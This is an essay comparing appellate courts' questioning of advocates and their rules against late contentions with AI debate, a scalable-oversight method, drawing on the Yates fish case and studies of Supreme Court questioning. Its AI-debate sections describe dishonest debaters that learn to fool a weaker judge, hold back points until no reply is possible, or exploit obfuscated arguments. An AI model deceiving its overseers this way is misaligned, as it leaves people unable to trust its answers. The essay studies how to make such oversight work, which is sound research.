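# Judges Who Question the Debaters: Appellate Oral Argument, AI Debate and the Rule Against Late Contentions

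## Appellate argument and AI debate compared

In oral argument, lawyers for the two sides of an appeal stand before a court and answer its questions. Appellate judges review a lower court's decision for error, usually as a panel, and have normally read both sides' written arguments before the hearing. They therefore interrupt, and a lawyer may get through only a few prepared sentences before the first question. Judges also rarely consider a new ground for deciding the case if a lawyer first raises it at the hearing.

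AI debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check. Two capable models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a debate judge who knows less than either of them (a person or a weaker model) decides which answer to believe. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In many versions, the judge reads without asking questions, and the debaters may introduce new grounds at any point.

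In both appellate argument and AI debate, the judge knows less about the matter than the two sides arguing it and relies on their disagreement to bring out what the decision requires. Two practices of appellate courts, pointed questions and a rule against late arguments, might therefore help a debate judge reach reliable verdicts. How much weight the courts' experience deserves depends on how closely the two procedures match.

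### From the trial record to a written opinion

The losing party in a US federal trial court can normally take the case to a court of appeals, but the government cannot appeal a not-guilty verdict, according to U.S. Courts' *Appeals*. The court of appeals hears no witnesses and takes no new evidence, the Judicial Learning Center notes. Its three judges work from the record, the fixed body of evidence and filings from the lower court. In Indiana, the two sides generally agree on the facts by this stage and mostly dispute the law, according to the Court of Appeals of Indiana's *About the Appellate Process*.

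Each side files a written argument, called a brief, before any hearing. The appellant, who brings the appeal, tries to show that the trial court made an error and that the judges should reverse its decision. The appellee answers that the decision was correct, or that any error was too small to affect the outcome. The American Bar Association adds that the appellant may then file a second brief in reply. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 28, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires the appellant's brief to state the issues, the appellant's contentions and the reasons for them, with citations to legal authorities and the relevant parts of the record.

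A contention is a distinct ground for deciding the case one way. Suppose an appellant's brief argues that the police searched a house unlawfully. At the hearing, citing another precedent on searches would support the same contention, but arguing that the trial judge also misdirected the jury would raise a new one. An advocate who fails to raise a contention in time forfeits it, and one who deliberately gives it up waives it. Both doctrines rest on party presentation, the principle that the parties, not the court, choose the issues. Under a late-argument rule, the decision-maker disregards a contention first raised after a set stage, or considers it only on conditions.

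Judges decide some appeals on the briefs alone. When they hear oral argument, each side usually gets about 15 minutes for what U.S. Courts describe as a structured discussion of the legal principles in dispute. The Supreme Court of Texas, in *Rule 59.3. Purpose of Argument*, instructs advocates to emphasise and clarify their written arguments, assume that every justice has read the briefs, and be ready for questions.

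At least two of the three judges must then agree on the outcome, and they write an opinion explaining it, according to the Ventura County Public Defender. A federal panel's opinion often binds the lower courts of its circuit, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *U.S. Federal Courts 101*. The panel's decision is final in most appeals, though a larger group of judges from the same court may rehear the case, and the US Supreme Court may agree to take it.

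### From a question to a reward

Debate is an answer to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how people or weaker models can supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly. Developers train many models by rewarding the outputs that human raters approve. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that only seems correct, the training teaches the model to give answers that seem correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the proposed remedy as using a second system, also beyond human ability, to scrutinise the first.

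In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge picks the winner, following an instruction to favour, for example, whoever said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, so one agent gains exactly what the other loses. The model trains by self-play, in which copies of it debate each other and the rewards shift it towards whatever wins. Because human time is expensive, a second model that predicts human verdicts would judge most of the debates. After training, users can take the model's opening answer and skip the debate.

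An appeal settles one case for the people in it, while a verdict in AI debate training matters mainly because thousands of verdicts together shape the debaters' habits. Random errors by the judge therefore do limited harm, but if debaters can fool the judge in a predictable way, they learn to do it.

Experimenters usually change the debate game so that they can measure how well the judge decides. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) took questions about short stories and paired the right answer with a wrong one. They randomly assigned one debater to defend the right answer (the honest debater) and the other to defend the wrong one (the dishonest debater). Both debaters had access to the story, but the judge did not. The judge first recorded how likely each answer seemed. The debaters, most of them people standing in for future AI systems, wrote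 opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and the debaters then took turns until the judge chose to stop. Debaters could quote the story verbatim, and the interface highlighted these quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. At the end everyone learned the correct answer.

In interactive debate, the judge can question the debaters between rounds, whereas in static debate the judge only reads the transcript. Michael and colleagues compared their debates with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who defends the wrong answer half the time. Their judges were right more often in the debates. Some protocols also include cross-examination, where one debater questions the other and the judge can see the answers.

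### Why a less capable judge might still choose well

The method rests on one claim in the 2018 proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge had not thought of either fact and did not need to, because each debater had a reason to raise the fact that hurt the other's case.

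Their other illustration is the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two strong programs play on from that move and see which wins. The complete case for an answer may be a tree of points and counterpoints too large to show anyone. A debate follows one path through the tree, and if both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Complexity theory supports this for idealised players who always find the best move. Whether it holds for real models and human judges is an empirical question, as they concede.

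Because a debate follows only one path, Alice should lose if she answers the point about Bali by switching to Hawaii. Bali was enough to beat Alaska, and by switching she has in effect admitted it. This is the nearest thing in the original proposal to a late-argument rule, and the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran gives it some support. Two programs had access to an image of a handwritten digit. The judge, an image classifier, received only the few pixels that the programs revealed in turn. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When one program argued for the true digit and the other had to name its false digit in advance, the program arguing for the true digit won 88.9% of the games. When its opponent could leave its claim open and adapt, the figure fell to 74.4%. With four pixels the drop was larger, from 85.2% to 59.7%.

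The comparison is fair because the experimenters played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. Early commitment made lying harder. But the liar committed only to an answer, and a late-argument rule would demand more by making debaters commit to their grounds for it. The game also used no language, and the players could search for good moves with full access to the judge. The experiment gives a reason to test such a rule on real debates, but little idea of how large the effect would be.

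The central claim fails wherever a lie is easier to tell than to expose, as in an obfuscated argument, a long argument known to contain an error that neither debater can locate. Buhl and colleagues list the absence of such arguments among the key assumptions that a safety argument based on debate would need. The judge is the other weak point. Irving and colleagues ask whether any reply could move a person who already believes the opening lie. They also suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. This check bears directly on late arguments, because if each new statement still changes the judge's opinion at the very end, the debate is not working.

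### Matching the parts

An appeal resembles the protocol of Michael and colleagues more than it resembles the original game, because their version has a fixed source text and a judge who speaks.

| Appeal | Interactive debate | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Record from the lower court | Verified quotations from the source text | Appellate judges can consult the whole record; the debate judge sees only what debaters choose to quote |
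| Briefs | Opening statements | Briefs answer one another in sequence; debaters write their openings at the same time |
| Questions from the bench | Judge turns | Appellate judges can interrupt; the debate judge waits for a turn, and also shows the debaters a current probability for each answer |
| Rebuttal | Last round | The clock ends a hearing; the debate judge decides when to stop |

The last row matters more than it may seem. An appellant who saves a few minutes for rebuttal knows that nobody will answer it. In the story debates, no one could be sure which round was the last. Michael and colleagues recommend keeping it that way, so that debaters always argue as if an opponent might still refute them. This uncertainty partly substitutes for a rule against late arguments, but a judge can still stop right after a debater makes a new point.

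### Limits of the comparison

Appellate judges are legal experts who reason at least as well as the advocates, but they have not spent months on the case as the advocates have. A person overseeing a system more capable than any human would lack ability as well as information. The story experiments reproduce only the information gap. Because most systems in 2018 were still weaker than people, Irving and colleagues proposed replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" by giving the debaters a source that the judge cannot see. Court practice is therefore a reasonable guide for a judge who is short of facts, but a poor one for a judge who could not follow the argument even with all the facts.

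Courts also have no answer key to check their decisions against, whereas Michael and colleagues could score every verdict. A higher court may reverse a panel, but that is one more judgment by people of the same kind. Findley (2012), in *Adversarial Inquisitions*, a law review article about wrongful convictions, goes further, arguing that criminal appeals deal almost entirely with whether the trial followed the rules rather than with what happened. A researcher can find out whether questions from the bench change how judges vote, but it is much harder to establish whether they make the votes more correct, because for most appeals no one can say independently what the correct vote was.

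The panel is a further safeguard because three judges can correct one another's misunderstandings. Their written opinion also exposes their reasoning to colleagues and higher courts. In the story debates, a single judge reported a probability. Adding judges would be easy, and the 2018 proposal suggests a majority vote among several as one remedy for bias.

Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candour. Under Minnesota's version of the rule, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and must correct a material one already made. The lawyer must also disclose any directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction that the other side has not mentioned. These duties do not require the lawyer to be impartial. *Appellate Lawyers and the Truth* singles out the ban on false statements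 and the duty to disclose adverse authority as vital for lawyers who handle appeals.

A dishonest debater has no such duties. Its job is to win with a false answer, and it can fake anything except the verified quotations. When an appellate judge asks whether any precedent goes the other way, the lawyer risks professional discipline for hiding one. A dishonest debater gives whatever reply seems most likely to win, so much of what makes questioning useful in court may not carry over to AI debate. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael suggests building a substitute into training. The judge would accept arguments only from debaters who follow agreed rules of good faith, and the opposing debater would help enforce them. This still depends on the opponent catching a breach and convincing the judge of it.

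Irving and colleagues contrast AI debate with legal argument and with competitive debating. Lawyers argue for whoever hires them, but debaters in the original game choose which answer to defend and may even defend the same one, so the rules don't force anyone to lie. Debate is closer to a courtroom when sides are assigned, as in the story experiments. Competitive debaters lose credit for leaving any argument unanswered, whereas in the original game it is enough to expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the others stand. Appeals also differ from the original game in this respect, because an appellant with two independent contentions can lose the first and still win on the second. A court can therefore drop a late contention and decide the rest of the case as before, which may be harder in a debate that has narrowed to a single disputed point.

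### Ambush and the neutral investigator

Michael and colleagues themselves compared debate with litigation, though they had trials in mind more than appeals. Common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom use an adversarial system, in which each side's representative tries to win by any means the rules allow. The theory is that two zealous advocates will bring out the best evidence. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, where there was no opponent to expose an omission, judges often never got the key evidence out of a dishonest expert.

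They also list critics' objections to the system. Outcomes depend on the advocates' skill and tricks. Prosecutors have more money than defenders and better access to laboratories and crime scenes. Trials are so slow and costly that defendants accept plea bargains against their own interests. Partisan handling of witnesses distorts the facts. Advocates can also keep much of their evidence secret until the trial, hoping to catch an opponent unprepared, which critics call "trial by ambush".

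Some of these problems are easier to fix with machines. The same model can argue both sides, which removes differences in skill, and long debates cost far less to run than long trials. Equal skill matters because, as Findley argues, adversarial testing exposes falsehoods only when the adversaries are roughly matched. The 2018 proposal rests on the same assumption, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one could not refute.

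The complaint about ambush fits appeals badly. Findley was writing about criminal trials, where neither side has to reveal most of its evidence in advance, and he set appeals outside the scope of his article. On appeal, the record is fixed and each side has read the other's briefs. The remaining surprise is a new contention at the hearing, which a late-argument rule guards against. AI debate falls somewhere between a trial and an appeal. Both debaters have the same source text, so neither can hide evidence from the other. But the judge has not seen that text, and a debater can hold back a telling quotation or a new ground until the opponent has little chance to reply.

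The usual alternative to the adversarial system is the inquisitorial one, in which a neutral magistrate manages the investigation and presents the evidence with the sole aim of finding the truth. Michael and colleagues argue that a single AI system doing the magistrate's job would first need a direct incentive to seek the truth, and that supplying this incentive is the problem debate is meant to solve.

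The reply holds against any AI investigator whose honesty nobody has established, but it doesn't rule out borrowing less from the inquisitorial system. Findley proposes a mixture in which lawyers alternate between prosecuting and defending, and both sides help guide the investigation. A debate judge who asks questions takes on a small part of the magistrate's role, while the debaters still supply the evidence. A human judge can do this without anyone having to trust a model to be neutral. An AI judge raises a milder form of the same problem. Michael and colleagues would train that judge on human verdicts and keep checking it against new ones, so its questions and rulings could be no more trustworthy than those verdicts.

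## How appellate judges question advocates

Appellate judges usually arrive at a hearing with some idea of who should win. US Supreme Court justices have by then read hundreds of pages of briefs and have often seen similar legal questions in earlier cases, according to Fritze's May 2026 CNN report, *Oral arguments are taking forever. Supreme Court justices have had enough*. Justice Samuel Alito told a conference of judges that month that he inevitably has "a tentative idea" of the outcome before argument. Questions let a judge test that idea on the advocates, who know the case best.

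### From the briefs to the rebuttal

The case of John Yates, a Florida fisherman, shows how appellate judges question advocates. An officer found undersized red grouper on his boat and told him to keep them as evidence, but Yates had them thrown overboard. Prosecutors charged him under section 1519 of the federal criminal code, a provision Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. It forbids destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. The maximum sentence is 20 years, though Yates got 30 days. He appealed, arguing that a fish is not a "tangible object" in the sense Congress meant. The transcript of *Yates v. United States* (2014) contains the full oral argument before the Supreme Court.

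His advocate, John Badalamenti, had spoken four sentences when Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg interrupted to ask why "tangible object" should mean less than "other object" in section 1512(c), a provision of the same act that covers physical evidence of every kind. He replied that when Congress uses different words in one act, it means different things. Other justices then changed the subject, but four pages later in the transcript Justice Elena Kagan returned to Ginsburg's question and said she hadn't understood the answer. Badalamenti relied on the principle that a general word at the end of a list covers only things like the ones before it. Kagan pointed out that "other object" fits that principle at least as well.

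Under this pressure he relied less on the word "tangible" and more on the verbs around it. The statute also punishes anyone who "makes a false entry in" a listed item, and nobody can make a false entry in a fish. He had mentioned this in his opening, but the follow-up showed how much his case depended on it.

Fritze describes Justice Sonia Sotomayor, a former prosecutor, as quick to cut off advocates who avoid a direct answer. In a March 2026 argument about asylum seekers, she pressed a government lawyer for nearly three minutes. When he tried to return to what he saw as the question before the court, she began to interrupt again, and Chief Justice John Roberts asked him to complete his answer. An advocate who sounds evasive to a judge may sincerely think the question is irrelevant, and needs a chance to say so.

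Judges can question an advocate even during a rebuttal that the opponent cannot answer. Badalamenti saved four minutes for rebuttal, after the government's lawyer, Roman Martinez, had spoken. He began by correcting Martinez, who had told the justices that Yates never argued that the statute was too vague to enforce, a concern Justice Stephen Breyer had raised himself. Badalamenti cited the pages of his brief that made the argument. Breyer answered that Yates had not raised it in the lower courts, and Justice Antonin Scalia soon interrupted on another matter.

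### What an answer tells the judge

Kagan asked Badalamenti whether his "whole argument" came down to a few verbs. A clarifying question like this forces the advocate to commit to one version of the claim. A good answer gives the judge something definite to hold the advocate to later, while a bad one repeats the brief or quietly changes the claim. A judge can notice that two versions conflict without knowing which is true. It took an opponent who had read both briefs closely, Martinez, to point out such a conflict. He said that Yates treated the word "tangible" as unimportant in his opening brief, but as the key difference between the two statutes in his reply brief.

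Judges also ask where the support for a claim is. When Martinez said that many laws used similar wording to cover all physical evidence, Kagan asked where they were, and he named six provisions in section 1512 and sixteen in state law. In an appeal about disputed evidence, a judge would similarly ask for a page of the record. A precise reference is very useful to a less informed judge, who can check it without trusting the advocate. But it proves only that the passage exists, not that the advocate chose it fairly. Failing to supply a reference is only a mild warning sign, since people forget page numbers.

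A judge who poses a hypothetical case keeps the advocate's principle and changes the facts. Badalamenti's principle was that a "tangible object" is a device designed to preserve information. When asked, he said that this covered a new iPad with nothing on it, but not a typewriter used to write an incriminating document or an empty filing cabinet, which is only a container. The distinction looks strange, but he applied it consistently, so a listener could work out what he would say about the next object. His answer to Ginsburg was worse at first. She asked why destroying a letter from a murder victim should violate the statute when destroying the murder weapon would not. He replied that it was remarkable for the government to use the statute in a murder case at all. When she asked again, he said that it covered the letter but not the weapon. An advocate who attacks the example tells the judge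 nothing about the principle, and may be avoiding a result that would discredit it.

Other questions seek a concession. Sotomayor asked whether prosecutors could have charged Yates under section 1512(c) instead. Badalamenti said it was possible, but his defence would have been that Yates did not act "corruptly", as that section requires. Martinez later called this his opponent's most important concession. He argued that if another part of the same act protected fish, nobody could say that Congress would never have wanted an Enron law to do so. Ginsburg immediately reminded him that section 1512(c) had a stricter requirement about the defendant's state of mind.

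An admission against the advocate's interest is strong evidence for a judge who cannot check the point alone. The best answers concede what is indefensible and explain why the position holds without it. Refusing to concede anything suggests that the advocate will defend any claim. But advocates also concede too much by mistake. Hummels, in *Distributing Draft Decisions Before Oral Argument on Appeal*, a 2004 law review note, warns that one misstep on a question inviting a concession can lose a case.

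Breyer asked Badalamenti for the best way to narrow the statute. Badalamenti offered his reading of "tangible object", but Breyer objected that it would not help, because someone who tears up a government questionnaire about recycling has destroyed a document. He asked Badalamenti to focus on "not your problem" but "my problem". Badalamenti replied that keeping documents is not a great burden now that people have flash drives, and eventually suggested limiting the statute to business records. Ginsburg asked whether running a fishing vessel wasn't a business, and he agreed that it was, so the improvised limit did not distinguish his client. A sound limit follows from the reason for the rule, so an advocate can usually explain it before a judge raises an awkward case.

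These inferences are weaker than they feel in the courtroom. Hummels quotes Justice Robert Jackson, who said that as an advocate he made three arguments in every case: the one he planned, the disjointed one he gave, and the devastating one he thought of in bed that night. Hummels also cites the view that a short hearing is a poor place to get a considered answer to a new idea. A judge who knows less than the advocate should therefore give little weight to hesitation. A contradiction, a missing source or a refusal to apply the proposed rule is better evidence, and a smooth advocate can't hide these for long if the judge keeps asking questions.

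### The photograph and the catch log

Near the end of Badalamenti's main argument in the Supreme Court, Justice Anthony Kennedy asked whether the fisherman would be liable if he had photographed the fish and then destroyed both the fish and the pictures.

This should have been easy to answer, because a photograph preserves information and so the statute covers it on Badalamenti's reading. He did say that a picture was a permanent account of an event, but in the same answer he called the fish a record, apparently by a slip, and said that a photograph was not a "tangible object". Kennedy asked whether a piece of paper was a physical object, and then whether it was an object. Badalamenti said yes to both. Kennedy then asked about old-fashioned film, which Badalamenti called a record. Kennedy finally asked whether destroying the picture would violate the statute, and Badalamenti said it would.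 Kennedy remarked that it seemed "very odd" that a person could throw away the fish but not the picture of it.

Badalamenti agreed, and tried to use the oddity against the government by calling the whole prosecution absurd. He then volunteered a second example. If Yates had thrown overboard a sheet of paper with the day's catch logs on it, the statute would have applied, "and we concede that". Sotomayor immediately asked why, if destroying the log was a crime, it was absurd to prosecute a man for destroying a different piece of evidence with the same aim. Badalamenti retreated, saying he had not meant to overstate the point, and repeated that the log and the picture were records. Scalia suggested that 20 years for the log would be just as absurd. Badalamenti agreed, and Kagan observed that the statute still clearly covered the log.

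Much of the confusion in this exchange was harmless. Whether a photograph is a "record" or a "tangible object" makes no difference, because the statute covers both. A judge who marked Badalamenti down for stumbling over the labels would have been judging only his preparation. Sotomayor's question mattered more because it showed that his reading treats two acts differently even though they do the same damage to an investigation. The only reason he offered for the distinction was the words Congress chose. The harsh penalty could not justify it either, since it applied equally to the log. None of this proved him wrong, because legislatures do sometimes draw odd lines, but the justices could now see the consequences of accepting his reading.

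Alito later tested the government's reading in a similar way, asking about a fisherman on federal land who caught one undersized trout, saw an inspector coming and threw it in the lake. Martinez first corrected an impression he had given about how often prosecutors bring such cases. He then accepted that the statute would apply if the man acted deliberately to escape liability, saying, "That's what the statute says." The answer weakened his case, but it was a good one. He also argued that Yates's reading would not remove the harshness, because the statute would still cover equally trivial cases about documents. A listener could check that argument against Breyer's questionnaire.

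Yates won by five votes to four in February 2015. The court held that a "tangible object" is one used to record or preserve information (SCOTUSblog, *Yates v. United States*). Alito supplied the fifth vote in a separate opinion, relying partly on the phrase about false entries, which makes no sense outside record-keeping (ABA Journal, *Is a fish a 'tangible object'?*). In her dissent, Kagan used the comparison that Badalamenti had volunteered, writing that a fisherman who dumps undersized fish is no less blameworthy than one who shreds the catch log for the same reason (Kagan, 2015, *Yates v. United States*).

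The tone of the questions did not reliably predict the justices' votes. In *Justices Consider Whether Tossing Out Fish Destroyed Records*, Liptak (2014) reported for the *New York Times* that most of the justices seemed troubled. Scalia had asked Martinez what kind of "mad prosecutor" would risk sending Yates away for 20 years, and Kennedy had joked about renaming the law after the grouper. Yet both sided with the government by joining Kagan's dissent. A judge may press hardest on the side he expects to support, to test whether its position holds up.

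### Time limits and turns

Until 1849, Hummels notes, the Supreme Court set no limit on argument, and a single case could take days. The court now schedules an hour for most cases. William Rehnquist, Roberts's predecessor as chief justice, sometimes cut advocates off mid-sentence when time ran out.

With nine justices competing to ask questions during that hour, advocates struggled to speak. In October 2019 the court announced that justices would generally not question a lawyer during the first two minutes. *Justices Plan to Let Lawyers Speak for First 2 Minutes* (Rubin, 2019) contrasts this change with the recent bombardment of questions. The two minutes give the advocate time to state the claim before the justices challenge it, but not much more.

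The pandemic forced a bigger change in 2020, when the court began hearing arguments by telephone. Because the justices could not see one another, they took turns in order of seniority, with a few minutes each. The New Republic later described the time limits as strict and the exchanges as stilted. But taking turns also led Justice Clarence Thomas, who had rarely spoken at argument before, to ask questions. This format may draw useful questions from judges who dislike competing to speak.

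When judges take turns, it is harder for one to build on another's question. Kennedy's photograph led to Sotomayor's challenge about the log just moments after Badalamenti's concession. Under the telephone rules, Sotomayor would have had to wait for her turn, and Badalamenti would have had time to prepare an answer. The story debates of Michael and colleagues are closer to the telephone format than to the courtroom, although their single judge could return to the same point at every turn.

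When the justices returned to the courtroom in October 2021, they combined the two systems (Bloomberg Law, *U.S. Supreme Court Adopts Hybrid Argument Format for New Term*, 2021). After two minutes without questions, any justice may interrupt until the advocate's time expires. Each justice may then question the advocate alone, in order of seniority. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society, the aim is to help advocates present their arguments and to give every justice an equal opportunity to ask questions.

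The new format made arguments longer, by about 18 minutes each in its first term, according to a law firm's count in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Arguments Get Longer to the Delight of Advocates* (2022). By the 2025–26 term the average was just under 90 minutes, Fritze found, and an argument over President Trump's tariffs, scheduled for 80 minutes, lasted nearly three hours. The format is probably not the only cause. SCOTUSblog also cites the falling number of cases, which leaves the justices more time for each.

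Longer sessions do not necessarily mean more questioning. Alito has complained of too much "speechifying" and too few real questions. Tonja Jacobi, a law professor who studies interruptions at the court, says in Michigan Public's *Supersized arguments at the Supreme Court are testing the patience of justices* (2026) that the justices mostly use the extra time to speak to each other. Alito has also objected to the order of turns, protesting during an argument in March 2026 that Sotomayor, his junior, would be able to answer him but he could not answer her. Thomas defends the format because it leaves nobody able to claim they were denied a say, and many advocates like dealing with one justice at a time.

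According to Bloomberg Government's *Roberts Hints at Changes to ‘Too Long’ Supreme Court Arguments* (2026), Roberts said in May 2026 that arguments had become too long and "maybe not as focused as usual", but that he would not change the format on his own. In early September he was still considering changes for the term that began on 5 October.

### Showing the advocates a draft decision

In most courts, advocates have to guess what is troubling the judges. Hummels takes the phrase "appellate ambush" from a California government lawyer who was questioned only about the merits of his case. The court then decided the case on a procedural issue that nobody had mentioned at the hearing. A few courts have tried to prevent this by telling advocates beforehand how they expect to rule.

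In 1982, a division of the Arizona Court of Appeals in Tucson began sending out draft decisions, each written by one judge before the panel had conferred or voted. In October 1990, a California appellate court in Riverside adopted a version in which the panel voted first and the advocates received the opinion seven to ten days before argument. *Tentative Oral Opinions* (Stein, 2013) explains that this change was smaller than it sounds, because judges across California already had a nearly finished opinion at argument and the Riverside court only let the advocates read it. Judges prepared opinions that early because the state constitution withholds the salaries of appellate judges who leave a case undecided for more than 90 days after its submission.

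Supporters of showing advocates a draft opinion before oral argument say it lets the advocates go straight to the step in the court's reasoning that seems wrong. They also value the openness, because a draft exposes a misreading of the record while the judges can still correct it. The Riverside court reported that arguments became shorter and more focused, and that some parties dropped their request for a hearing after seeing the draft. When its judges disagreed, they instead sent a memorandum listing the issues that divided them.

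Other judges have been wary. Robert Thompson, a California appellate judge who favoured the idea, wrote in 1975 that his colleagues welcomed it like "a porcupine at a dog show". He said they worried that it would delay cases, commit a panel to its first position, show the public how much court staff contribute to opinions, and turn argument into criticism of the judges' own work. The risk of committing the panel too early is the most serious. A judge who has written and circulated 20 pages may defend them out of pride when someone finds a flaw, which makes it harder for the losing side to change the judge's mind.

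A Los Angeles appellate court tried to reduce this danger. From December 2011, its judges usually announced their likely ruling at the start of argument and briefly summarized the reasons. Justice Elizabeth Grimes told Stein that judges become "invested" in opinions they draft, and that the court did not want to commit itself publicly to a full text. But the judges had normally written an opinion by then, so the oral summary may do more to make them appear open-minded than to keep them so. Advocates also have no time to research a reply, because they first hear the likely ruling when argument begins.

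The practice can discourage argument as well as sharpen it. The Riverside court was short of judges, and its presiding justice recalled filing 315 opinions of his own in one year. The court sent its drafts with a notice strongly suggesting that a hearing would be pointless. In *People v. Pena* (2004), the California Supreme Court ordered it to stop using that notice but approved of tentative opinions as long as they were truly tentative. Much of the praise for these programmes comes from judges who ran them, and shorter hearings are not evidence of better decisions. Stein found in 2013 that no other California court had copied the written version.

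The judges in Michael and colleagues' story debates also revealed a provisional view, by showing the debaters a probability for each answer. Debaters can see from the probabilities who is losing, but not why. A draft opinion includes the judge's reasons, so an honest debater can correct a specific misunderstanding, but a dishonest one can also see exactly which doubt to remove. Judges could instead ask the debaters about the points that still divide or trouble them, as in the Riverside memorandum. This would give the debaters something to answer without committing the judges to a verdict.

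## Whether questioning changes how courts decide

Chief Justice Roberts counted the questions in 28 Supreme Court cases and found that the justices had asked the losing side more questions in 24 of them. Larger studies have confirmed the pattern. But a judge can ask the weaker side more questions without learning anything from the answers, so the pattern alone does not show that questioning affects decisions, let alone that it improves them.

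### More questions for the losing side

Epstein, Landes and Posner (2010), in *Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court*, tested Roberts's observation on 2,952 cases from the court's 1979 to 2007 terms, using computer counts of the justices' questions to each side and the words in those questions. Each side faced about 56 questions on average. The petitioner faced 6.6 more questions than the respondent (the side defending the lower court's decision) when the respondent won, and the respondent faced 4.5 more when the petitioner won.

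Petitioners won 62% of the cases. They won 71% when they faced fewer questions than their opponents and 53% when they faced more. Counting words instead of questions gave a slightly wider gap, 72% against 50%.

The number of questions alone predicts the winner poorly. Petitioners who faced more questions still won more often than not. From these figures, always predicting that the side asked more questions would lose would have been right about 59% of the time, compared with 62% for always predicting that the petitioner would win.

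The count is more informative when combined with other facts about a case. Epstein and colleagues controlled for the term, the subject and whether the federal government was a party. With equal questioning, the petitioner won about 63% of the time. If the respondent was asked the average 56 questions and the petitioner 81, the petitioner's estimated chance of winning fell to 52%. It fell to 33% if the petitioner was asked 125, which would be an unusually rough hearing. They report that an earlier study of the 1979 to 1995 terms, by Timothy Johnson, Ryan Black and others (2009), also found that the court tended to rule against the side that was asked more questions.

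The imbalance almost disappears in close cases, so question counts are least helpful for predicting the results that are hardest to guess. When petitioners won by nine votes to none, they faced about 51 questions and their opponents 59. When they won by five to four, each side faced 57.5.

Counting questions also doesn't distinguish friendly ones from hostile ones. Shullman (2004), in *The Illusion of Devil's Advocacy*, attended ten Supreme Court arguments and scored each question from 1 (most helpful to the advocate) to 5 (most hostile). Questions to the eventual losers averaged 3.80, and questions to the winners averaged 2.87. After seven of the cases were decided, she used the patterns in them to predict the other three. She got all three outcomes right but misjudged some individual votes.

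The test covered only three cases, two of them about the same California sentencing law, and someone guessing at random would get all three right one time in eight. The scores also depended on one listener's judgment. Justice Breyer was equally hostile to both sides, so his tone alone would not have revealed his vote, but he asked almost three times as many questions of the side he went on to oppose. Scalia's tone in the *Yates* argument did not predict his vote either.

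### Testing a weak case or persuading colleagues

Epstein and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. In what they call the legalistic one, judges ask questions to find out how strong a case is. When an advocate answers both a question and its follow-up poorly, the judge concludes that the case is weak. Alternatively, the judge already leans against one side after reading the briefs and questions that side hardest to check whether its case is as weak as it looked. In this second version, which Justice Ginsburg suggested, the judge has doubts before asking any questions, but a good answer could still remove them.

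In the other explanation, which they call realistic, judges have mostly made up their minds and use questions to influence one another. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, explain why judges would do this through the lawyers. Judges rarely discuss a case before the hearing. At the conference afterwards, they speak in a fixed order, often just announcing their votes, and interrupting a colleague is a serious breach of etiquette. At the hearing, a judge can imply that a lawyer's argument is ridiculous without insulting a colleague who accepts it. A stream of questions can also keep a lawyer from reaching their best points. Rehnquist and Ginsburg acknowledged that justices sometimes ask questions for their colleagues' benefit.

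Some of the data fit the search-for-truth explanation better. The number of questions to the federal government's lawyers was an especially strong predictor of the outcome. The government won about 76% of the cases it brought as petitioner, but its estimated chance of losing was 53% if its lawyer faced 125 questions and the opposing lawyer faced an average number. Epstein and colleagues conjecture that the justices trust these lawyers' competence and honesty, so a doubt that even they cannot dispel is strong evidence of a weak case.

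Justice Kennedy often cast the deciding vote in close cases. In the 2004 to 2007 terms, the number of questions he asked each side did not predict his vote, although the same count did predict the votes of most of his colleagues. An undecided judge who wants to get the case right would probably question both sides this way.

The unanimous cases are also some evidence against the idea that justices ask questions mainly to persuade their colleagues. The imbalance in questions was largest in those cases, where the fewest colleagues needed persuading, though the justices could not be sure of that during the hearing.

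Other findings are more consistent with justices persuading one another. Justice Thomas, who questioned only five advocates in 229 cases, tended to vote against the side his colleagues questioned more, as did Justice Kennedy. Persuasion would produce this pattern, but so would a weak case that drew questions from some justices and lost the votes of others, even if no justice influenced another.

Most of the justices also directed more of their questioning at parties they were likely to oppose ideologically, which suggests that many of their leanings predated the hearing. In the 2013 book, Epstein and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 cases in which Breyer, Scalia and Souter spoke the most and asked the fewest questions seeking information. Apart from the nearly silent Thomas, Alito spoke the least and asked the most such questions.

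Epstein and colleagues conclude that both motives play a part. They had not expected their data to rule out either, because they think judges who care about influence and reputation will often serve their own interests by following the law.

A debate judge who sits alone has no colleagues to persuade through questions, but can still arrive favoring one side and ask questions that reflect that preference. Debaters could then infer which side the judge favors from the number and tone of the questions, much as Shullman did, even if the judge never showed them a probability.

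### How often judges change their minds

The question counts don't show whether a hearing changed anyone's vote, because nobody recorded how the justices would have voted without it. Two judges on the federal court of appeals for the Eighth Circuit, Myron Bright and Richard Arnold, kept such records for cases decided between September 1982 and June 1983. *Oral Advocacy Before the United States Supreme Court* (Johnson, Spriggs and Wahlbeck, 2007) reports that Bright's view changed in 31% of cases and Arnold's in 17% (26 of 157).

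A tally kept at the time is better evidence than a general recollection, though it still depends on each judge's account of his own thinking. The gap between the two men is large for judges on the same court, so how often argument changes a judge's mind seems to depend a good deal on the judge.

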